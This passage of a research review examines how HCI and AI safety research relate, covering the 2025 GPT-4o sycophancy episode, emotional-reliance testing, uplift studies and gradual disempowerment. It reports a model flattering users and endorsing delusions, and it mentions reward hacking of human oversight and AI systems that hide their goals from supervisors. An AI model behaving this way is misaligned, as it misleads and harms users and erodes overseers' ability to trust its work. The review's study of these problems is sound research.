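Neither collection contains papers from CHI or CSCW, so both omit the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Buçinca and colleagues. Anyone who cites the 83.1% or the 95.4% as the distance between HCI and AI safety is extrapolating from AI ethics.

FAccT only partly represents HCI, since the focus area that includes HCI made up 24% of its accepted papers in 2026. The HCI researchers who publish there have chosen a conference about fairness and accountability, so they may know the ethics debate better than other HCI researchers and may be more critical of the safety community. Researchers at CHI who study code review or medical decisions might have more in common with safety researchers, or might never have heard of them, and the FAccT figures don't show which.

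To measure the distance directly, researchers would need to sample AI papers from CHI and CSCW and oversight papers by safety researchers, then count how often each community cites the other. They would also need to record whether each citation affected the citing work, since a passing mention in a list of related research is weak evidence of influence.

There is some evidence of contact between the communities. The organisers of *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, a workshop described in a 2025 paper, come from HCI, CSCW, machine learning, AI safety and governance. One had started a special interest group on human-AI alignment at CHI in 2025, a CSCW workshop the same year, and a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Another leads partnerships and research on risks and social effects in OpenAI's Safety Systems team. The list of organisers shows that some people move between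 the communities, but not how many of the thousands of authors at CHI do.

### What companies and universities publish about AI in use

Another way to avoid missing conferences is to select papers by institution. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities wrote the papers. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, a research database that is not limited to particular conferences, so CHI and CSCW papers could be among them, but Strauss and colleagues don't report the venues.

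With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, a broad category that includes both alignment and bias. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. They then searched all the generative AI papers for words that point to high-risk uses and effects, such as "hospital", "finance", "misinformation" and "persuasion".

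Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' matched. Medicine accounted for 9 company papers and 53 university papers, misinformation for 8 and 53, and what Strauss and colleagues call behavioural topics for 6 and 16. None of the behavioural papers dealt with addiction to AI or relationships with it.

The behavioural count is a rough measure of research on interaction harm. Its search terms were variations on sycophancy, addiction, persuasion and reward hacking, the last of which needn't involve a user. They did not include "overreliance" or "trust", so the search could miss an experiment like Bansal's. Different terms might raise or lower the total, but it would have to rise a great deal before research on people's behaviour made up a large part of these institutions' work.

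Strauss and colleagues found that company safety research concentrates on aligning and testing models before release. They attribute this partly to commercial incentives, because a company that publishes a study of harm caused by its own product gives material to regulators and potential plaintiffs. They also attribute it to a belief in existential risk, which is a version of the distraction argument. The topic counts are consistent with both explanations but can't distinguish between them, because they don't show why companies chose those topics.

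Companies have records of what users ask and how the systems respond, but academics rarely see them. An HCI researcher can recruit sixty doctors for an experiment but can't find out how often a million users accepted a wrong answer last month. Company papers are also cited more, averaging 78 citations each against 22 for the universities' papers. If companies study models before release and everyone else reads the companies' papers, studies of people using AI can look marginal even when they are good.

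The collection ends in March 2025 and covers only published research. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the reports that companies issue with new models, so some safety tests that involve people would not appear in the count.

### What researchers think of studying people

For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. They recruited participants mostly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which was founded to bring the two communities together. Bo and her co-authors work mainly on HCI, responsible AI and system safety, and all have run studies of people. One of them, Shalaleh Rismani, had proposed a method from safety engineering at the Stanford workshop.

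Of the 93 respondents, 32 did technical work, 25 worked on law, policy or economics, and 10 on philosophy. The other 26 were in a "sociotechnical" group that included HCI, psychology, social science and empirical research on fairness. The survey was therefore open to HCI researchers whatever conferences they attend, unlike the two studies of conference papers, although Bo and colleagues don't say how many took part. Most respondents (77 of the 93) named more than one research area, which fits the large number of mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's data and again suggests that people cross the boundary more often than papers do.

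Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how useful they found different methods for studying four risks. The current risks were programmers losing their skills and biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring. The future risks were the loss of minority languages and human extinction. For each risk, some methods involved people, such as testing employees' programming over time, and others didn't, such as an automated benchmark. Bo and colleagues then calculated how many points higher participants rated the methods with people.

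| | Effect on the advantage of methods with people |
|---|---|
| Starting point: sociotechnical researcher, serious current risk | +0.74 |
| The risk is low | −0.38 |
| The risk is in the future | −0.33 |
| The participant is a technical researcher | −0.32 |
| The participant works on governance | −0.24 (could be chance) |

Adding these effects together, a technical researcher rating a serious current risk would score methods with people 0.42 points higher than methods without them (0.74 − 0.32). For a serious future risk, the advantage shrinks to 0.09, almost nothing, while a sociotechnical researcher would still favour methods with people by 0.41. Technical researchers therefore see value in studying people, but little extra value for the dangers that the safety community worries about most.

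The result depends on the survey's examples, because each combination of severity and timing had only one. For extinction, the methods involving people were working with expert testers who try to make a model misbehave and interviewing teams that had deployed powerful systems. The survey didn't include an experiment on whether supervisors notice that an AI system is deceiving them. Technical researchers might have rated a debate experiment much higher than an interview, so the 0.09 is weak evidence about how they value oversight research.

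Technical researchers collaborated with other disciplines less often than the sociotechnical and governance groups did. Yet researchers in all the disciplines wanted to do more research with people than they were doing. Participants also wanted more studies in real settings than in laboratories.

Some of the interviewees' doubts about such research concerned its quality. One governance expert called existing randomised trials of human-AI interaction "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled". Another interviewee questioned how experimenters measure trust. A technical researcher in industry pointed out that companies update their models too often to test every version on people. These objections are reasonable, and HCI researchers make some of them too.

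Other reasons had more to do with status and habit. Several interviewees preferred uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's performance on a task, to interviews or observation. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. A researcher in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. A doctoral student whose supervisor cared mainly about benchmarks planned to study people's needs but make the thesis look like ordinary AI research. If others do the same, surveys of papers will miss some HCI work.

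The sample limits how far these results apply. Only 7 of the 93 participants worked in industry, where much of the safety research happens, and more than 90% were in North America or Europe. People who had attended a conference meant to unite safety and ethics were probably friendlier to other disciplines than most. Bo and colleagues argue that the real gap between technical and sociotechnical researchers is therefore larger than the one they measured, which is plausible but would take a broader sample to confirm.

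### Time, money and human-washing

Participants also rated how much various obstacles had kept them from research with people, from 0 (no effect) to 4 (a great effect). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8, while worries about publication and careers averaged about 1. The disciplines didn't differ significantly on time, funding or participants, but technical researchers rated uncertainty about methods higher than sociotechnical researchers did, at 1.9 against 0.87.

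The interviews suggest that studies of human-AI interaction can cost far more than computational research. One technical researcher had planned a human-AI interaction study using neuroscience methods, which would have cost about $300,000, but had to drop it after losing a grant. Another interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000. Each figure is one person's estimate, and the neuroscience study was an expensive kind. Paying 200 online participants $10 each for a simple experiment would cost $2,000, but one interviewee thought that relying on crowdworkers and students makes the results less relevant. Doctors are harder to reach, and a scholar who does field research estimated that it can take ten times as long to produce a smaller study.

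Automated tests are cheaper and faster than human studies, which gives them an advantage even when nobody thinks they are better. One interviewee described a colleague in the middle of a large human study who wanted to return to benchmarks, where a few months' work brings a good result. A laboratory that needs to decide whether to release a model next month has a similar reason to prefer an automated test. Human studies are also harder to run outside universities, because many companies and non-profits have no ethics committee to approve experiments on people.

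Bo and colleagues want funders to allow for these costs and to stop wording their calls to imply that only technical work is welcome. They also warn against simply requiring human studies. They use the term "human-washing" for including people in a study superficially so that it looks valid. For example, a laboratory might ask ten employees whether a warning message is clear and then claim to have tested human oversight. The test would not show whether people obey the warning when they are busy, or whether they notice a mistake that comes without one.

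The same danger applies to one technical interviewee's suggestion that HCI research might appeal more to safety researchers if its authors changed their wording and stated motives. This would be fair for a study like Bansal's, which already measures whether people catch an AI system's mistakes, but it would be human-washing for a satisfaction survey, because the new wording would imply evidence about supervision that the survey never collected.

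## Interaction harms in safety reports, tests and research calls, 2025–2026

The survey by Bo and colleagues collected opinions, but companies decide which tests a new model must pass, governments decide which risks their reports cover, and funders decide what research to ask for. From 2025, their documents gave more space to harms that HCI researchers had long studied, including overreliance and emotional dependence.

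### A flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, users complained that the chatbot was flattering them. It praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it supported delusions and destructive plans. Safety researchers already called this sycophancy, and Ren and colleagues had included a test of it in *Safetywashing* the year before.

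OpenAI at first treated sycophancy as a problem of style. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* discusses ChatGPT's "default personality" and points out that one default can't suit all 500 million weekly users.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train the model, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

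The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, and the small share of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. Some of its researchers were already studying emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

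HCI research gave good reason to distrust the A/B test, because user approval is a poor measure of harms that users enjoy. Buçinca and colleagues had found that people who like an interface more may do worse when the AI is wrong.

People classified the sycophancy episode differently. OpenAI filed its May post under "Product". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted. He was describing an alignment failure, since OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, prohibited sycophancy. In the May post, OpenAI also listed mental health and emotional over-reliance as safety concerns, and promised that personality faults could block future launches.

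Ten days before the update reached everyone, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its plan for severe risks from new models. It left persuasion to be covered by its usage policies and the Model Spec.

### Emotional reliance becomes a test category

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. It announced the change in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which it filed under "Safety". The new test category is much better evidence than the heading that OpenAI had come to see emotional reliance as a safety issue. The heading is weak evidence because the post also covers suicide and self-harm, for which OpenAI already had safety tests.

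OpenAI distinguishes healthy use from patterns such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment, which would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it had recently announced. The estimate is uncertain, because even a good detector produces many false alarms when looking for something so rare.

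The company reported that its updated model handled these conversations much better.

| What OpenAI measured | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations | Automated graders | 97% acceptable, up from 50% for the previous GPT-5 |
| Real conversations | OpenAI's own estimate | About 80% fewer poor responses than the August version of GPT-5 |
| 507 responses in difficult conversations | Clinicians | 42% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o |

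The clinicians found the smallest improvement of the three measurements, although they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. They should have found the largest if OpenAI was right when it claimed, in the weeks after GPT-5's launch, that GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. The three measurements used different conversations, so this does not prove that the automated graders were too generous. The clinicians also disagreed with one another in roughly a quarter of cases.

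OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that the new test did not exist when the August model came out. When OpenAI later ran it on that model, the score was 0.507, compared with 0.976 for the October version. OpenAI had built the test from cases its models handled badly, so the low score does not mean that half of ordinary conversations went wrong.

These tests measure what the model writes, so researchers also have to study users to find out what they do afterwards. A response that encourages a lonely user to see friends can meet every rule, and the user may still stay at home and talk to the chatbot for another three hours.

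### Where system cards put these harms

OpenAI's safety tests still covered emotional reliance a year later. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists it as one of six categories in the tests for users under 18, along with self-harm, sexual content, eating disorders, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI also states that the model should not encourage dependency-forming relationships with users of any age.

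OpenAI now treats emotional reliance as a safety matter, but does not include it among the catastrophic risks it tracks, which can bring its strictest safeguards. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company assessed the newer GPT-6.2 Astra for risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that improve AI.

Anthropic divides the subject differently, treating sycophancy as a matter of alignment and user wellbeing as a matter for its usage policies. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 puts sycophancy in the alignment assessment, next to the model's capacity for sabotage. The summary of the Claude Opus 4.6 card (Anthropic, 2026) lists "user wellbeing evaluations" as a separate item among the safety tests, though the new item may only mean that existing tests had gained their own heading. The Claude Opus 5 card groups user wellbeing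 with child safety and bias.

Reducing flattery can make a model too discouraging. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports much less sycophancy than in the previous version but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which discourage users too much or lecture them.

Company researchers can also study these harms in records of real use. ThePrint describes an Anthropic study that drew on a million randomly sampled conversations, plus 100,000 with user feedback, to measure how often Claude was sycophantic when people asked for guidance. Anthropic used the results to train later models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, points out that apart from a few company reports, little is known about how chatbots affect the beliefs and mental health of hundreds of millions of users. It also cites a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's testing was badly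 inadequate.

Independent testers now test some of the same subjects. In August 2026, Transluce, an AI evaluation organisation, published tests of 77 model variants on 14 behaviours related to mental health. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in crisis, using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic to make them realistic. Newer models responded much better to people in obvious danger but still sometimes struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide. The security company Gray Swan includes "dark patterns" among the 17 indicators in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Harry Brignull, a user experience designer, coined that term in 2010 for interfaces that trick people into choices they did not intend.

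Transluce had a clear ethical reason to simulate users, since nobody should test a faulty chatbot on suicidal people. But emotional reliance usually develops slowly, and researchers can study it with volunteers.

### What the trials with people found

In March 2025, a month before the flattering update, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Four of them worked at OpenAI. Most worked at the MIT Media Lab, including Pattie Maes, who had defended software agents in her 1997 debate with Shneiderman.

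"How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use" (2025) reports a four-week trial that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day and collected more than 300,000 messages. Participants were randomly assigned to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Voice at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than free conversation. In every group, people who used the chatbot longer each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

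The researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial can compare designs but can't show whether people would have been better off without one. But it followed people for a month, which few experiments on AI advice do. OpenAI staff helped write the paper, yet by the company's account, its work on emotional reliance was still separate from its release process when the GPT-4o update went out.

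In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared advice from eleven leading models with advice from people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. When members of a Reddit forum had agreed that a poster was in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster about half the time.

They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, stating their hypotheses and analysis before they collected the data. Participants received either flattering or more candid responses about a personal conflict, and in one experiment they discussed a real conflict of their own with the AI. A single conversation with a flattering AI made people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still trusted the flattering version more and were more willing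 to use it again.

Cheng's team measured intentions straight after the conversation, so the experiments don't show how many people later failed to apologise. But they do show the problem with training on users' approval, since people preferred the harmful response. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about its thumbs-up ratings after releasing the model to the public, and an experiment of this kind could have warned the company beforehand.

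### Human autonomy in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is a research review by more than 100 experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 governments. The 2026 edition sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with the last defined as risks that arise from wide deployment across society. Its chapter on systemic risks has one part on the labour market and another on human autonomy.

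Bengio and colleagues list the loss of critical thinking, automation bias and the effects of AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners, under autonomy. They report that companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of more loneliness and less contact with others. They also cite a study of doctors who used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. After several months with the tool, the doctors' detection rate without it was about six percentage points lower than before. Bainbridge had described this kind of skill loss in 1983. The colonoscopy study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the decline.

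The 2025 edition had no section on autonomy. Its systemic risks included the environment, privacy and copyright. It did discuss a passive form of loss of control, in which people stop supervising AI because they trust it too much or can't keep up with it, so automation bias was a possible route to catastrophe in that edition. The new section gives research on reliance more space, but puts it in a different chapter from loss of control, which the report classes as a malfunction. Readers who care mainly about loss of control could easily miss the connection.

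### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues made that connection in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system planning to take it. They start from the idea that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so the government has a reason to keep them reasonably content even when it would prefer not to.

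If AI does the work more cheaply, there is less need for people. Each decision to replace a person can be sensible on its own, and anyone who refuses may lose to a competitor who doesn't. A state that collects most of its taxes from AI companies depends less on its citizens, much as some oil-rich states do now. People could still vote and complain, but with less leverage. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another, for example when companies with great economic power shape laws and culture. People might eventually be unable to reverse the process, and the researchers count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe.

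In this argument, relying on AI becomes dangerous even when the AI makes no mistakes. A doctor who is right to follow a better diagnostic system every time would get a perfect score on Bansal's and Buçinca's tests, but may still belong to a profession that is losing influence.

One objection is that people would have AI help too. If systems do what their users want, citizens could ask them to watch for a loss of power and help organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that a warning helps little if anyone who acts on it alone loses money. Laws can solve some problems of this sort, as they have with child labour and pollution, so the argument must explain why governments would fail here. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to fail because they would come to need their citizens less, but have not shown how quickly that would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect adoption to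 take decades, would see plenty of time to respond.

Two of Kulveit's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, later looked for signs of the process in individual conversations. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), they and colleagues at Anthropic used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude by whether the chatbot might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. One example is a user who sends a partner messages written by Claude without changing them. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. The researchers could not see what happened after the conversations, so they measured the potential for harm, not actual harm. An argument about existential risk had led safety researchers to study people using a chatbot for everyday problems, which is the usual material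 of HCI.

### Uplift studies

Uplift studies have done more than any other research to make experiments with people respectable in safety work. Testing a model alone can show that it answers biology questions well, but finding out whether a beginner could use those answers requires a study with people.

In January 2024, OpenAI published an early experiment on whether GPT-4 helps people make a biological threat. It gave related tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. People with GPT-4 scored slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. In May 2025, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that participants who used the model while planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63%, against 25% for those with only the internet. Each group had about ten people.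 Anthropic released the model under stricter protections partly because of evidence of this kind, so an experiment with human participants contributed to a decision about catastrophic risk.

The largest published laboratory trial found a much smaller effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to use the internet with or without language models. They worked in a physical laboratory on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus.

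| Outcome | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.24 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, though the second comes close (p = 0.059). The group with language models also did better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The first row represents only five people against four, so the trial would probably have detected a fivefold gain in complete successes but could easily have missed a modest one. The models also date from mid-2025 and are well behind current ones.

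*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such experiments a standard part of safety testing. It applies to harmful tasks the same comparisons used in the 2024 meta-analysis of people working with AI, which Michelle Vaccaro led, and calls the result "a core AI safety metric".

They want every study to measure people alone with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with AI. Their main measure is

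U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people alone

U is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, so if 10% of participants succeed without AI and 50% with it, U is 5. To test whether people add anything to the AI, researchers can instead divide by the success rate of people alone or AI alone, whichever is higher. Since testing dangerous tasks directly would be unethical, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend harmless substitutes, and want researchers to show that results on one substitute predict results on similar tasks. Behavioural scientists usually guard most against reporting an effect that isn't there, but Vaccaro and colleagues consider missing a real one worse in this case. They therefore say studies need enough participants to detect a dangerous gain with 95% probability.

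The ratio can mislead when success is rare. If nobody succeeds without AI, a single success with AI makes U infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that deserves the highest scrutiny. In a trial like Hong's, where about one person in twenty succeeded, one lucky participant could trigger that warning. Reporting the raw counts beside the ratio would help.

Vaccaro and colleagues find that the companies' uplift studies have too few participants, lack control groups and use methods that cannot be compared with one another. They also observe that researchers on human-AI collaboration have studied writing and medicine at length but largely ignored malicious uses. HCI researchers cannot simply take over the uplift studies, because a method that works for average users may miss a determined attacker.

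Recent company exercises still have some of these weaknesses. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had people work on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results: 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI for dangerous abilities, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI tools for. AI made them 19% slower, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

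METR's trial measured how a tool affects people at ordinary work, so it would have suited CHI. It was labeled safety research because of METR's reason for running it, which was that faster programmers could speed up AI development. Bowman's experiment on scalable oversight was also labeled safety research because of its purpose.

### The UK institute's new name, and what funders ask for

Some institutions narrowed their idea of safety in the same period. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Vaccaro and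 colleagues want national institutes to register and review uplift studies.

The British institute stopped working on bias, one of the central subjects at FAccT, but continued to study users. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, includes a survey of about 2,000 people in the UK, a third of whom had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year. The institute apparently could treat harm to how people feel and decide as a security matter, but not unfair treatment.

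Bo and colleagues complain that funding calls are worded as if only technical work were welcome. This is truer of some calls' titles than of their contents. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, offered about $40 million in a call titled "Technical AI Safety Research". Most of the call's 21 research areas concern models' internals or behaviour. However, one is reward hacking of human oversight, in which a model learns to please the people who check its work without doing it well, and researchers can hardly study that without people. The UK institute's Alignment Project, a funding programme that opened in July 2025, includes cognitive science and invites research on how to find and reduce human supervisors' systematic errors.

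An HCI researcher who read either call closely could find a topic that fits their work, but they might skip Open Philanthropy's if they saw only its title. Both calls also invite research on people as supervisors of AI. Studies of lonely users or of doctors losing their skills would not fit as easily, although both would be relevant to catastrophic risk under Kulveit's argument.

### HCI researchers who take up alignment

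HCI researchers have also approached the safety community on their own initiative. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, the 2026 CHI workshop, uses the term "bidirectional human-AI alignment" for a process in which developers adjust AI to human values and people learn to question it, correct it and work with it. Its organisers write that HCI's voice had been "notably absent" from alignment workshops at machine learning conferences. They are advocates, and they support the claim with only three workshops from 2024.

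Their events show interest from both sides. The 2025 workshop at ICLR received more than 100 submissions, and a session at CHI that year filled its room with over 100 people. The 2026 programme included a keynote by Lama Ahmad of OpenAI. She and another organiser, Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT, had co-written the paper on the four-week trial with Fang.

The workshop uses "alignment" differently from the safety community, for whom the difficult case is an AI system that hides its real goals. The workshop's themes include values, interfaces, evaluation and long-term adaptation between people and AI, and its organisers say little about deception. A safety researcher could welcome these themes and still object that people who adapt to a deceptive system will adapt in the wrong direction.

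Interfaces for human feedback are closer to the safety community's own work. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, argues that alignment researchers treat the interface people use to judge AI output as an "implementation detail", although it affects the data that trains the model. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, its raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs to learn from and ranking nine yields 36, so showing raters more answers produced up to six times as many comparisons per prompt.

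Shi also describes DxHF, an interface that breaks two long answers into separate claims and links the ones that correspond, so that a rater can compare them point by point without holding both texts in memory. In a 2025 experiment with 160 people, Shi and colleagues found that DxHF raised the accuracy of judgements by an average of 5% but that people took about 18 seconds longer. This is a usability experiment whose result bears directly on how a model learns. The gain is small, and Shi presents using such interfaces for scalable oversight as a future opportunity.

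### Any harm, or only the worst

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would settle the labels by defining AI safety. They ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, regardless of what people now mean by the term. They judge each candidate by whether it explains what the field's typical projects have in common and whether using it would reduce harm. They conclude that the broad Safety Conception, which covers work against any harm from AI, does best on both.

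On the explanatory test, they point out that most technical safety research uses existing models and applies equally to small and large harms. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. A definition limited to catastrophe would separate problems that share a cause.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that nothing useful is ruled out in advance if researchers choose projects, and governments choose advisers, by how much harm each choice is likely to prevent. If the field admits only work on future catastrophes, two papers can report similar experiments on existing systems, but only the one that mentions future systems will count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping, and their example closely fits the experiments by Bansal and Bowman. A narrow definition would also let companies advertise their work on distant dangers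 while resisting rules for current products.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that broadening the field would not mean neglecting catastrophic risk, which would lose only its automatic priority. Work on it would still come first if it prevented the most harm, and if it didn't, the narrow field was less safe than the broad one. They want researchers to discuss present and catastrophic harms at the same venues, AI laboratories to have no separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders to accept projects that don't mention existential risk.

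This answer works only if people can compare very different harms fairly, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that technical work on existing systems is much easier to assess. In a merged field, a study that prevents 1,000 measured misdiagnoses would therefore have an advantage over one that might slightly reduce the chance of an unprecedented disaster, even if the second were worth more. A separate budget protects work like the second study, whose benefits nobody can yet measure.

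A defender of the narrow definition can also argue that other people already have reasons to deal with visible harms. Users noticed within days that the GPT-4o update was flattering them, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. A system that hid its intentions would attract no such complaints. But this argument applies poorly to emotional reliance, because users like what harms them and may not complain for months, if at all.

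The narrow definition also has a practical use, because a funder who wants to prevent extinction needs a name for that work, such as "AI existential safety". But the funder could use that term in a budget without claiming that all other work is unrelated to safety.

The documents from 2025 and 2026 partly follow Harding and Kirk-Giannini's advice. OpenAI and Anthropic now test for sycophancy or emotional reliance as part of safety, and the *International AI Safety Report* covers the loss of skills and companionship with chatbots. Human-AI interaction research, the field that studies these harms, has made less progress toward becoming part of safety work. OpenAI's October 2025 post mentions user research as one way to measure risk, but the figures it published came from automated graders, estimates based on its own traffic, and clinicians. Experiments with people are an established part of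 safety work mainly for testing whether AI could help someone build a weapon. No company has announced a requirement to run a trial of emotional reliance like Fang's before a release.
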